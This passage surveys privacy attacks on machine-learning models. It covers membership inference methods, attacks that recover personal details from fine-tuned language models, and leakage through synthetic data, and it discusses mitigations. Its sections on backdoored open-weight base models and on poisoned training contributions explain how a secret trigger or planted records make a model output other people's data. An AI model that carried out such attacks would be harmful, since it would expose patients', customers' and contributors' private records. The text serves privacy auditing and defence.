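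The HIV clinic's model is one such case. Medical studies are another, since taking part can indicate that a person has the disease under study, as Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) note in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*.

If a bank trains a model on the transaction histories of customers it suspects of fraud, those customers could use the model to find out that the bank is watching them. Each history looks ordinary, and the customer already has it in their bank statements, so they could test whether it was in the training data. A utility that trained a model on network captures from suspected intrusions would run a similar risk, because an intruder could test their own traffic and learn whether the utility had noticed them.

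Developers also run these attacks before releasing a model to measure how much it reveals. A successful attack proves a leak but, as with extraction, a failed one is weak evidence of safety. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits how well any possible attack can succeed.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the candidate record and infers that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold. This is unreliable because some text is easier to predict than other text, whether or not the model trained on it. A standard apology has a low loss under any competent model, while a note that mixes two languages may have a high loss even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) is one of several works to conclude that such uncalibrated attacks mostly identify records that were absent from training.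 A low loss is poor evidence that a record was in the training data, though a very high loss is good evidence that it was not.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, solves this by asking how the loss on this particular record changes when a model trains on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It has five steps:

1. The attacker gathers records from the same population as the target model's training data. An auditor inside the organisation has them already, while an outsider needs a good substitute.
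2. The attacker trains many reference models with the same recipe as the target, each on a random half of these records. Every record is then in the training data of about half the models.
3. The attacker computes the loss of the candidate under each reference model and sorts the results into two groups, IN for models that trained on the candidate and OUT for the rest.
4. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group, using the group's mean and standard deviation.
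5. The attacker computes the candidate's loss under the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

likelihood ratio = height of the IN curve / height of the OUT curve

Suppose the customer's chat has a mean loss of 2.0 in the IN group, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a mean loss of 2.6 in the OUT group, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If its loss under the supplier's model is 2.1, the height of the IN curve at that point is 1.76 and the height of the OUT curve is 0.33. The ratio is 5.3, which favours membership. A loss of 2.5 would give a ratio of 0.07, which favours non-membership. The standard apology might have a loss of about 0.4 in both groups, so its ratio would be close to 1 and the attack would be inconclusive. The simple threshold would have flagged it.

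For models that sort inputs into classes, the original attack replaces the loss with ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class, because this quantity follows a bell curve more closely. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test finds more members at the same rate of false alarms, but only if the two curves being compared are accurate.

Training models that include the candidate takes the most computation, since a new candidate may require new models. An offline version trains only OUT models and measures how unusual the target's loss would be among them. In the example, about 4.8% of models that never trained on the chat would have a loss of 2.1 or lower. This takes less computation, but the attacker no longer knows what the loss would look like after training on the candidate, and the offline version is usually weaker.

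### True positives, false positives and AUC

The attacker still has to choose how high the ratio must be to conclude that a record was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of real training records that the attack flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. The two rates are equal for random guessing. Raising the threshold lowers both.

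Researchers often summarise an attack's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC. It is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random record that was not in the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC gives every false positive rate equal weight, including rates so high that a positive result would be worthless. An attack that identifies 1% of training records with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.505, yet if the model was trained on one record from each of 50,000 patients, the attack exposes 500 of them.

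Carlini and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. By that measure, most earlier attacks did poorly, and LiRA was ten times as powerful. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on a small image classifier, this measure and AUC ranked two attacks in opposite order. A simple loss threshold had an AUC of 0.60, and offline LiRA had 0.56. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold identified 0.097% of the training records, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

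### How much a positive answer proves

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates were in the training data. The share of flagged records that are real training records is

share = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of candidates that were in the training data, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. If half the candidates are members, 98.6% of the flagged records are real. Now suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data. The attack flags 70 of the 100, but also 999 of the other 99,900, so only about 6.5% of the flagged records are real.

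| Candidates that were in the training data | Flagged records that are real, at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 41.4% | 87.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 41.2% |

The last column keeps the true positive rate at 70%, which is generous, because a stricter threshold also misses more members.

Laboratory tests usually make half the candidates members, which makes the attack look more useful than it is for searching a large population, where few people are members. But some attackers already suspect a particular person. An employer who has seen a worker enter a clinic might put the chance that her record was used to train the clinic's model at 30% before running any test. After a positive result from the same attack, the chance is about 97%. The attack is therefore most dangerous to people already under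 suspicion.

An attacker also has trouble controlling the false positive rate. An auditor can set the threshold using the target model's own training records, but an outsider has to set it using reference models, and it may not carry over to the target. Jebreel and Sánchez, who trained 256 reference models for each test, aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on an image classifier trained with good safeguards against overfitting, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When members made up 1% of the candidates, on average only about two thirds of the flagged records had been in the training data, and this share varied widely from model to model.

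The same safeguards also weakened the attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the strongest version of LiRA found 10.3% of training records when the researchers copied the original set-up, 2.7% when they used heavier regularisation, and 0.5% when they started from a pre-trained model, while the classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97%. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, cut the share of training records found from 19.6% to 0.18% by training on cropped, mirrored and otherwise altered copies of each image.

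These results seem to conflict with the canary experiments, in which dropout and weight decay had almost no effect. The difference is probably that Jebreel and Sánchez's original classifier had a lot of overfitting to remove, since its loss was 71 times higher on new images than on its training images. A language model can memorize a random number without overfitting at all. Also, a hospital can mirror a photograph, but a comparable change to a patient note would alter its meaning.

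### RMIA, InfoRMIA and CAMIA

Several newer attacks try to match LiRA with far less training. RMIA, the robust membership inference attack from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), compares the candidate with many other records from the same population. For each record it first works out a lift:

lift = probability under the target model / average probability under the reference models

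The RMIA score is the share of population records whose lift is at most the candidate's lift divided by a chosen factor. Suppose the supplier's model makes the customer's chat eight times as probable as the reference models do, giving it a lift of 8, and the factor is 2. If 960 of 1,000 other chats have a lift of 4 or less, the score is 0.96. RMIA can work with as few as one or two reference models because the other chats show how much lift is normal, whereas LiRA needs many models to estimate this.

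Counting is crude, though. With 100 population records the score can only move in steps of 0.01, and many records tie at the top. InfoRMIA, Tao and Shokri's successor, replaces the count with a continuous score:

score = log(lift of the candidate) + D

D measures how far the target model's probabilities for the population records differ from those of the reference models. If the logarithm has base 2, the chat's lift of 8 contributes 3 bits. D is the same for every candidate tested against one model, so in that common case InfoRMIA ranks records by lift alone. This resembles the comparison with a second model in the 2021 attack on GPT-2.

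Tao and Shokri tested the attacks on GPT-2 models trained on news articles, with four reference models:

| Attack | AUC | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| RMIA, 100 population records | 0.857 | 0% |
| RMIA, 1,000 population records | 0.877 | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 0.864 | 1.8% |
| InfoRMIA | 0.878 | 12.0% |

The AUCs are almost the same, but the number of people an attacker could confidently identify differs. The comparison puts LiRA at a disadvantage because four models are too few to fit its curves well. Jebreel and Sánchez report that RMIA does not outperform LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 reference models, so the better choice depends on how many reference models the attacker has.

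InfoRMIA can also score each token separately, treating the rest of the model's vocabulary as the population. Token scores are useful because a record's overall score may be a poor guide to whether its sensitive part was memorised. On a dataset of texts with marked, artificial personal details, Tao and Shokri found that private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the others, and two of the ten most memorised texts contained no private details. Averaging could likewise hide a memorised account number in a long chat, or a memorised legal notice could make a harmless chat look exposed.

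*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) describes CAMIA, an attack that examines how the loss changes from token to token and needs no reference models. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, from the browser company Brave, where some of the researchers work, gives an example. After a paragraph about Harry Potter, almost any model will follow "Harry" with "Potter". A confident "Potter" is better evidence of memorisation when "Harry" is the only text before it.

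One of CAMIA's signals is how quickly the loss falls as the text goes on, since it tends to fall faster for training records. Another corrects for repetition by dividing the loss by the share of distinct tokens. A log of 200 tokens with only 50 distinct ones and a loss of 0.5 gets a corrected loss of 2.0. A patient note of the same length with 150 distinct tokens and a loss of 1.2 gets 1.6, so the note now looks more like a training record than the log.

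At a false positive rate of 1%, CAMIA raised the true positive rate from 20.1% to 32% on scientific papers, using the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia. It processed 1,000 texts in about 38 minutes on one graphics processor. On code from GitHub, the correction for repetition alone raised the true positive rate from 45.9% to 69.8%, about the level in the base-rate example. An attacker with access to a commercial interface that returns token probabilities would have the resources to run CAMIA, but not LiRA.

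Developers who only need to know a model's overall exposure can use methods that take even less computation. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data closely tracks LiRA's success. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) predicts LiRA's true positive rate from statistics of the simple loss attack. Neither method identifies which records are at risk, so an auditor who needs that information must still train reference models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the computation this takes as the main obstacle to routine audits.

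### Strong attacks on language models

Until 2025, researchers did not know whether membership inference did badly on large language models because the models leaked little or because limited computing power restricted them to weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran strong attacks in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion weights on subsets of a public web text collection. They trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens. Their largest experiments used more than 50 million records, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier work.

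Most of the attacks used 128 reference models. For any given record, half of these were trained on it (IN) and half were not (OUT). Using more models would have helped little, since going from 128 to 256 IN models improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The team first trained each model as developers commonly do, with 20 training tokens per weight and a single pass through the data.

| Weights in the model | AUC of LiRA |
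|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC reached 0.7 only when the researchers departed from normal practice. Against a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, though the total number of tokens was the same. Training the 140-million-weight model for ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

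The table is a poor basis for predictions about larger models because the AUC shows no steady trend and the biggest model has one seventieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset at about 8.3 million records and changed only the model's size, the true positive rate rose steadily with size. That experiment is closer to the situation of a company that moves to a bigger model while its archive stays the same. The company's data may also be more repetitive than web text, and the company may train on the data for several passes.

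The researchers regard their results as an upper limit for weaker attacks in the same setting. That is a reasonable working assumption, but an attack better than LiRA could raise the limit. The cost of training dozens of copies protects the largest models from LiRA more than any proven property of the models does. Fine-tuned models largely lack this protection because the public base model can serve as the reference. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found the base model more effective as a reference than specially trained alternatives.

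Hayes and colleagues then tested whether randomness in training changes the attack's answer about a given record. They trained 127 copies of the 302-million-weight model on the same set of about 500,000 records, changing only the order in which the records appeared. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but the answers for individual records varied. At a false positive rate of 2%, the answers for 18.4% of the training records were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the copies. Under a looser definition of instability, the share was 39.8%. One likely reason is that models partly forget records seen early in training, and the order differed for each copy.

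A record that gets a yes from half the copies is still very probably a training record, because only 0.03% of the records outside the training data had such unstable answers. A yes at a low false positive rate therefore remains useful evidence that a record was in the training data. The instability makes a no less reliable, along with any list of "vulnerable records" that an auditor draws up from a single run. An organisation that removed the flagged records and retrained could find a different set flagged the next time.

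The experiment also tested whether records identified by membership inference could be extracted. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were training records. In the usual 50-token test, the highest probability that the model would continue one of these records exactly was 0.0067, or about one reply in 150, and for most it was below 10⁻⁴³. An attacker can therefore infer that a model trained on a record even without a realistic chance of making the model reproduce it.

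### Mistaking a different dataset for membership

Hayes and colleagues could choose at random which records each model trained on, but researchers who study a finished commercial model cannot. These researchers often label some texts that were probably in the training data, such as older Wikipedia articles, as members, and some articles written after the model's training ended as non-members. Several attacks reached an AUC of about 0.8 on such tests.

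Tests of membership inference can mislead because the texts that were in the training data (members) differ from those that weren't (non-members) in ways unrelated to the model. For example, a text that reports the result of a 2026 election can't have been in the training data of a model finished in 2024, and a reader can tell this from the text alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested attacks that look only at the texts and never query the model. These attacks separated members from non-members better than the published attacks did, even on some datasets whose designers had tried to remove such differences. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise attribute most apparent successes on language models to shortcuts in the test design, although they argue that membership inference can still work.

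A membership test is flawed if a hospital trains a model on notes from 2025 and compares them with notes from 2026 that use a new discharge template. An attack that learnt to recognise the template would look very successful without showing whether any patient's record was in the training data. If the newer notes happen to be easier to predict, the comparison can instead hide a real leak.

Random assignment prevents differences between the training notes and the held-out notes from inflating a test's score. Before training, the hospital tosses a coin for each patient and holds back the notes of those who get tails. Notes that use old templates, describe rare diseases or run long are then equally likely to fall into either group, so a method that ignores the model has an expected AUC of 0.5. Any consistent advantage must come from the model. The hospital should assign patients rather than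 individual notes, because text copied between a patient's notes would otherwise end up in both groups.

If the model already exists and nobody held records back, the tester can at least measure how much differences between the datasets affect the test. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the whole test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any success there must come from differences between the datasets, so only the excess on the real target counts as evidence of training. CAMIA and similar attacks particularly need this check because their scores depend partly on properties of the text itself, such as its repetitiveness.

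Weak evidence adds up when someone tests a whole archive instead of one record, for instance when a company suspects a contractor of training on its support chats. Suppose an attack has an AUC of only 0.55 on single records, and the scores of records inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of equal width. The averages of the two groups then lie about 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is almost useless for testing one customer's chat. If the company averages the scores of 1,000 independent chats, the same gap is 5.6 times the random variation in that average, and the company could be nearly certain that its chats were used. But a small difference in style between its chats and the comparison chats would add up in the same way, so checking for such differences matters even more for an archive than for a single record.

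## Fine-tuning on an organisation's own records

Hayes and colleagues' membership inference attacks worked best against models trained for several passes over a smaller dataset. Developers rarely train this way in pre-training, but organisations normally do when they fine-tune. An electricity supplier, for example, might fine-tune a model on 5,000 support chats, with five passes over the data.

If the chats are about 500 tokens long, each is one part in 5,000 of the supplier's fine-tuning data. In a pre-training collection of 10 trillion tokens, the same chat would be one part in 20 billion, and training would normally process it once. Since memorisation seems to depend on a record's share of the data, fine-tuning puts the chat at far greater risk of being memorised. Fine-tuning is also usually the last stage of training, so no later training overwrites the chat.

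Much of what the records contain is also new to the base model. The model already gives high probabilities to ordinary sentences, so one like "we aim to reply within two working days" produces only a small gradient. A customer's name, village and account number have a high loss at first, so they produce large gradients. Much of what the model still has to learn is therefore specific to individual records.

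Developers can also compute the loss on every token of a conversation or only on the replies, a practice called masking. With masking, the model does not learn to predict the customer's own words, although it still reads them as context. Masking does not protect details that the reply repeats. If an agent wrote "I'm sorry to hear about your chemotherapy", the model learns to predict that sentence.

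Four studies from 2026 tested attacks that exploit fine-tuning. None counted how many real deployments meet the conditions its attack requires, so any estimate is a judgement based on how organisations usually build these systems.

### Recovering one person's details

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested whether an attacker who knows a person's name can recover that person's other details. They took medical and legal questions and answers from Reddit and assigned each exchange to an invented person. A language model then extended the conversations with tasks that need personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor, finding a nearby clinic or preparing a court filing. Each invented person appeared in about 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations on average. The details were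 artificial, so the base model could not have learnt them before fine-tuning. They made sure the details appeared in the assistant's replies, which count towards the training loss even when the user's messages are masked.

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The version used was from the fifth pass through the training data, when the loss on held-out conversations was lowest, so the leaks did not come from training it for too long. The attacker had no access to the weights or the base model but could read token probabilities. For each person, the attacker tried to recover a city of residence, an email address and a date of birth, usually by asking the model to complete a sentence such as "The date of birth of [name] is".

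Ordinary decoding can miss the most probable complete answer because it drops answers that start with an unlikely token. For example, a model may assign "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3" but assign the complete date "12/31" a higher probability than "12/11". The researchers' decoder, COVA, keeps hundreds of partial answers as it decodes and ranks the complete ones.

Common answers cause a different problem, since a model may give a popular birth date or a big city a high probability for anyone. COVA corrects for this by scoring each answer under two prompts, one that names the person and one that does not:

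score = ln P(answer | prompt with the name) − ln P(answer | prompt without the name)

Suppose a clinic's patient, Ana Kovacs, was born on 17 June 1984, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Candidate date | After "The date of birth of Ana Kovacs is" | After "The date of birth is" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | 0.002 | 0.004 | −0.7 |
| 17 June 1984 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 3.9 |

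In the first column, the common date is four times as likely as Ana's real birth date. But adding her name makes the common date half as likely and her real one 50 times as likely, so the subtraction ranks the real date first. COVA needs only a second prompt for this, while membership decoding, which uses a similar comparison, needs a second model.

COVA applies the subtraction only to its ten best cities or twenty best dates, and not to email addresses, which depend on the name anyway. The subtraction can therefore move the right answer higher in a short list but cannot add a new answer to the attacker's top fifty, so COVA's advantage at fifty guesses comes entirely from its wider search. Given only a name, COVA had the right city among its fifty guesses in 15.7% of attempts on the medical data, compared with 8.6% for the better of two standard methods.

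The next table shows how often fifty guesses included the right answer for the medical conversations. The researchers left out New York and Los Angeles because the base model named them for almost everyone.

| What the attacker knows besides the name | City, before fine-tuning | City, after | Email address, after | Date of birth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |
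| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 12.4% | 20.9% | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 21.0% | 0.4% |
| A summary of one or two sentences | 12.1% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
| Only the subject area and format of the records | 7.6% | 22.3% | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| The original conversation without personal details | 8.0% | 22.6% | 20.8% | 2.6% |

Some of this success is guesswork. Before fine-tuning, when given only a name, the model included the right email address in its fifty guesses for 7.9% of people, because many addresses contain the person's name. Fine-tuning roughly doubled that figure. In the legal conversations, where more people lived in a few common cities, the equivalent figure for cities rose only from 30.4% to 36.0%.

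An attacker who imitated the format of the records with a generic complaint, such as a headache, recovered cities about as well as one who had the person's whole conversation. A prompt's resemblance to the training data seems to matter more than the facts it contains about the person. This is a risk for an organisation because an outsider could learn the format by using its chatbot.

Dates of birth remained fairly safe. With only a name, the attacker did roughly as well as someone guessing fifty random dates from an 80-year span, which would include the right one about 0.17% of the time. An attacker who knew a patient's age could pick fifty of the 365 possible dates at random and succeed 14% of the time, far more often than by using the model.

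Given a name and only five guesses, the attacker found the email address in 4.6% of attempts and the city in 2.5%. A longer list of guesses helps more with email addresses than with cities, because a fraudster can easily write to fifty addresses, but a list of fifty possible cities is of little use.

Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary and five guesses, fine-tuning lowered the success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, but raised it by 4.8 points in the 7-billion one and 13.8 points in the 14-billion one. The rate rose about as much in Llama 3.1 8B as in the 7-billion Qwen model, but rose little in a DeepSeek model of similar size. Details that occurred more often did not consistently leak more, perhaps because none occurred ten or more times.

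The attack works without the full set of probabilities. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step and could not score a chosen answer under a second prompt, so the researchers left out the step that subtracts that score. Given only a name, the attacker still found 13.2% of email addresses within fifty guesses, up from 5.5% before fine-tuning.

A public chatbot that returns only text does not reveal these probabilities to an attacker, but a model that staff or business partners use through a programming interface often returns them unless someone has disabled this. The other condition, personal details in the replies, is common wherever a model drafts letters or fills in forms. Still, the researchers built most conversations around such tasks, so their data probably contained more personal details than a typical support archive.

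### Personal data that seemed forgotten

Later training overwrites only some of what a model has memorised, so an organisation's old records may still be recoverable after it trains the model on something else. Janus, an attack from 2024, showed that fine-tuning could bring back personal data from pre-training, but the attacker needed some real examples of the same kind of data. The attack in *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by having the model write its own examples.

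Researchers trained six open models, with about 0.1 billion to 4 billion weights each, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They then trained the models further on Wikipedia text that contained none of the pairs. This made the addresses harder to recover but did not fully remove them. GPT-2 Medium, for example, still gave the right address for 42 of 100 test names.

The attacker in this study has the released model and can fine-tune it. The attack, ReGap, prompts the model for the address for each name, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. It discards malformed answers and keeps the 50 with the lowest loss under the same model. It then trains a new LoRA adapter on those 50 for three passes, without checking whether any are correct.

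| Model | Addresses recovered before the attack | After ReGap | After training on 50 real pairs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21% | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 53.3% | no matched run |

It may seem odd that training on guesses about some people can bring back the addresses of others. The reason lies in the gradients. After one small training step,

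change in loss on the hidden addresses ≈ −step size × (gradient on the hidden addresses · gradient on the guesses)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Pairs that share a format can have similar gradients even if they share no names or addresses, so a step that lowers the loss on the guesses also lowers it on the hidden pairs. To test this, the researchers generated the examples from names that did not appear in the training or test data. None of the examples contained a test address, but recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3% in GPT-2 Medium.

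The researchers also checked that the adapters were not just teaching the model to guess addresses. They applied the adapters trained for GPT-2 Medium to an otherwise matching model that had never seen the 100 test pairs. That model gave the right address for 13% of the names both with and without the adapters. Some addresses were guessable because the researchers had derived the names from them. The improvement therefore depended on earlier exposure to the pairs.

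The effect has limits. When the researchers paired names with random 12-character strings, a model that had memorised 95% of the addresses recovered only 1% after the Wikipedia training, and ReGap did not raise that figure. ReGap also recovered almost nothing after an unlearning method had suppressed the addresses directly.

Li and colleagues warn that routine customisation can revive private data, but they did not test routine customisation. Their fine-tuning examples all asked for a named person's email address, and when they replaced those examples with generic questions, recovery stayed at 41%. They also planted the addresses in a separate training stage, so the results do not show how much personal data from real pre-training an attacker could revive without real examples.

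Anyone who holds a model's weights has the access this attack needs. An attacker using a hosted model would need the provider to offer both fine-tuning and token probabilities. The data must also follow a pattern, as company email addresses do, unlike randomly generated passwords.

### Base models with a backdoor

A dishonest supplier of open weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input, before a customer downloads the model. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted one that makes a model output user messages from its training data when given a secret instruction. The supplier trains this behaviour on its own data and publishes the model. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it output the customer's records. To use the backdoor, the supplier needs only the access that any user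 of the finished chatbot has.

Fine-tuning on whole conversations teaches a model to predict what users write, but outsiders usually can't see this text because a chatbot only shows them what it generates as the assistant. The backdoor gets around this protection by teaching the model to produce user messages in the assistant's replies, and this behaviour survives the customer's own training.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 records from one of two public datasets. In the most successful realistic case, the supplier recovered 76.3% of the user messages word for word. It could do this without knowing the data because people tend to start requests with the same few words. The 50 most common opening words in public collections covered 88.5% of the messages in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. When the supplier knew every opening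 word and how many messages began with each, it recovered 94.9% of the messages.

Reaching these rates takes many queries. The realistic attack sampled 2,000 replies for each opening word it judged genuine, from a list of up to 300 words, or up to 600,000 replies in total. The 94.9% rate required about a million. An organisation that limits queries and reads its logs may notice an attack this large, but a smaller one can still do harm. With 15,000 replies, the supplier recovered 39.6% of the messages from a seven-billion-parameter model with the backdoor and less than 10% from the same model without it.

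Customers would find the backdoor hard to detect, since it did not lower the models' scores on standard tests. Asking a model in plain language to repeat its training data can expose a backdoor with a similarly worded trigger, but not one triggered by a meaningless phrase. Further fine-tuning made the leak worse. The average match between the model's replies and real messages rose from 10.5% after one pass to 62.9% after ten. The attack also survived LoRA, safety training and rounding the weights to 8 bits. Differentially private training stopped it but badly reduced the model's accuracy.

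Masking user messages also stops it, without adding noise to the training. When the researchers computed the loss only on replies, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, less than half of what an ordinary model reached without masking. Several popular training frameworks, including Hugging Face's TRL in the version the researchers used, include user messages in the loss by default, so many organisations probably train on them without knowing it. An engineer can check the setting in minutes.

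A malicious supplier is probably much rarer, though nobody can tell from a model's ordinary behaviour whether it has a backdoor. Downloading weights directly from an established developer is less risky than using a version modified by an unknown person. The researchers recovered only user messages and did not try to extract the replies.

### Poisoned contributions

An organisation that trains on its customers' chats lets those customers write part of its training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one contributor could use this to extract what others wrote. Their attack assumes an untampered base model and an attacker who never sees token probabilities and knows only the general subject of the data.

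The attacker contributes ordinary questions and answers to the training data, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a given topic and gets one. Each exchange looks harmless, but together they teach the model to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data, some of which came from other people. Once the model is in use, the attacker asks it for questions on many topics and collects the replies.

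The researchers added 100 poisoned records, about 2% of the total, to 5,040 genuine ones and trained the model for three passes over the data. They then used an average of 100 replies for each topic in a list of mathematics and coding subjects. The table gives the share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

| Model | Mathematics, no poison | Mathematics, poisoned | Mathematics and coding, no poison | Mathematics and coding, poisoned |
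|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.4% | 8.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.9% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Before fine-tuning, no model produced more than about 0.5% of the questions, so ordinary fine-tuning leaked some data even without an attack. Poisoning raised the rate in every case, but by very different amounts. The rate also rose when the attacker made more queries, reaching 19.3% for the smaller Qwen model on the mathematics data.

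These rates are far below the 76.3% for the backdoored supplier, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes on mostly general requests and sampled many more replies. When Furukawa and Oprea ran the backdoor attack in their own setting, it recovered at most 4.5% of the questions and did worse than poisoning in all eight tests. An extraction rate from one study is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another organisation's data.

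Fifty poisoned records were enough to reach 8.8% with the larger Qwen model on the mathematics data. The researchers also report that a fixed number of poisoned records worked about equally well across fine-tuning sets of different sizes, so a larger archive may not weaken the attack.

The researchers screened the contributions with three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each record. The best set-up caught 39% of the poisoned records, but about 63% of the records it flagged were genuine. Most of the other set-ups caught none. Masking reduced the leak, but poisoning still increased extraction in most cases, because the attacker's exchanges put questions in the replies.

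The main results assume that the attacker writes both sides of the contributed conversations, as on a site where people upload transcripts. A customer talking to a company's chatbot controls only one side. To test this case, the researchers had a hosted model write the questions and answers at the attacker's request. The attack was usually weaker. For the larger Qwen model on the mathematics data, it recovered 3.5% of the questions instead of 8.4%.

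A company meets the conditions for this attack if it trains on conversations with the public and then lets the public use the model, which makes it the easiest of the four for an outsider to attempt. A hospital that trains only on its own staff's notes meets them only if an insider adds the poisoned data. The experiments used mathematics and coding questions, so they do not show how well the attack would recover support chats. The attacker can choose the topic of a request but not whose record comes out.

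## Synthetic operational data and what it reveals

All the attacks on fine-tuned models need some access to the model, so an organisation may prefer to keep the model and share only what it generates. The electricity supplier could use its model to generate 100,000 artificial chats and send them to a software vendor for testing. The vendor could not query the model or see its token probabilities, but the chats might still contain private information from the model's training data.

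### Why organisations share synthetic records

Removing names from real records has often failed to hide the people in them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs it believed were anonymous, and journalists linked many of them to real people within days. A year later, researchers uncovered viewing histories by matching Netflix's "anonymised" film ratings with public data. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) traces the interest in synthetic data partly to failures like these. Location data are especially hard to anonymise. Four time-stamped locations are enough to single out 95% of people, according to research cited in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

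Synthetic records seem to protect privacy because no row belongs to a real person. Hospitals could use them to let outsiders study patient outcomes, and banks could use them to work together on fraud detection, without sharing real records. Synthetic records can also add examples of rare events. For instance, a network operator may have millions of ordinary connections on file but only a few attacks, and a generator can produce more attack records for training a detector.

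However, generating a record does not make it anonymous. Training makes the real records more probable under the model, and generation samples from those probabilities, so a string the model has memorised can turn up in its output. If the supplier's model writes a particular customer's account number in one chat out of 10,000, the file of 100,000 chats will contain that number about ten times. The vendor could find it by searching for long numbers that recur in unrelated chats, since long numbers the model made up would almost never repeat.

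### Four generators of network traffic

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, measured such leaks in four generators of packet headers.

| Generator | Type | How it represents traffic | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetShare | Generative adversarial network (GAN) | Values in a table | Statistics and some header fields for each flow, including IP addresses |
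| NetDiffusion | Diffusion model | Bits drawn as pixels | Headers of up to 1,024 packets, without IP addresses |
| TrafficLLM | Language model (GPT-2) | Hexadecimal digits | Headers of the first packet |
| NetSSM | State-space model | Bytes | Headers of every packet in a capture |

A flow is the traffic of one connection between two machines. A GAN trains a network that produces records against a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real data, and generates new data by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A state-space model predicts the next token, as a language model does, but keeps a running summary of the sequence.

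The five datasets came from smart devices, from services such as streaming and video calls, and from networks under attack. The researchers split long captures into segments of up to 2,000 packets, which gave each dataset 480 to 1,103 captures and about 0.8 to 2.1 million packets. They designed the main tests to be hard for the attacker, who had no access to the models' weights. All the generators except NetDiffusion trained for one pass over the data.

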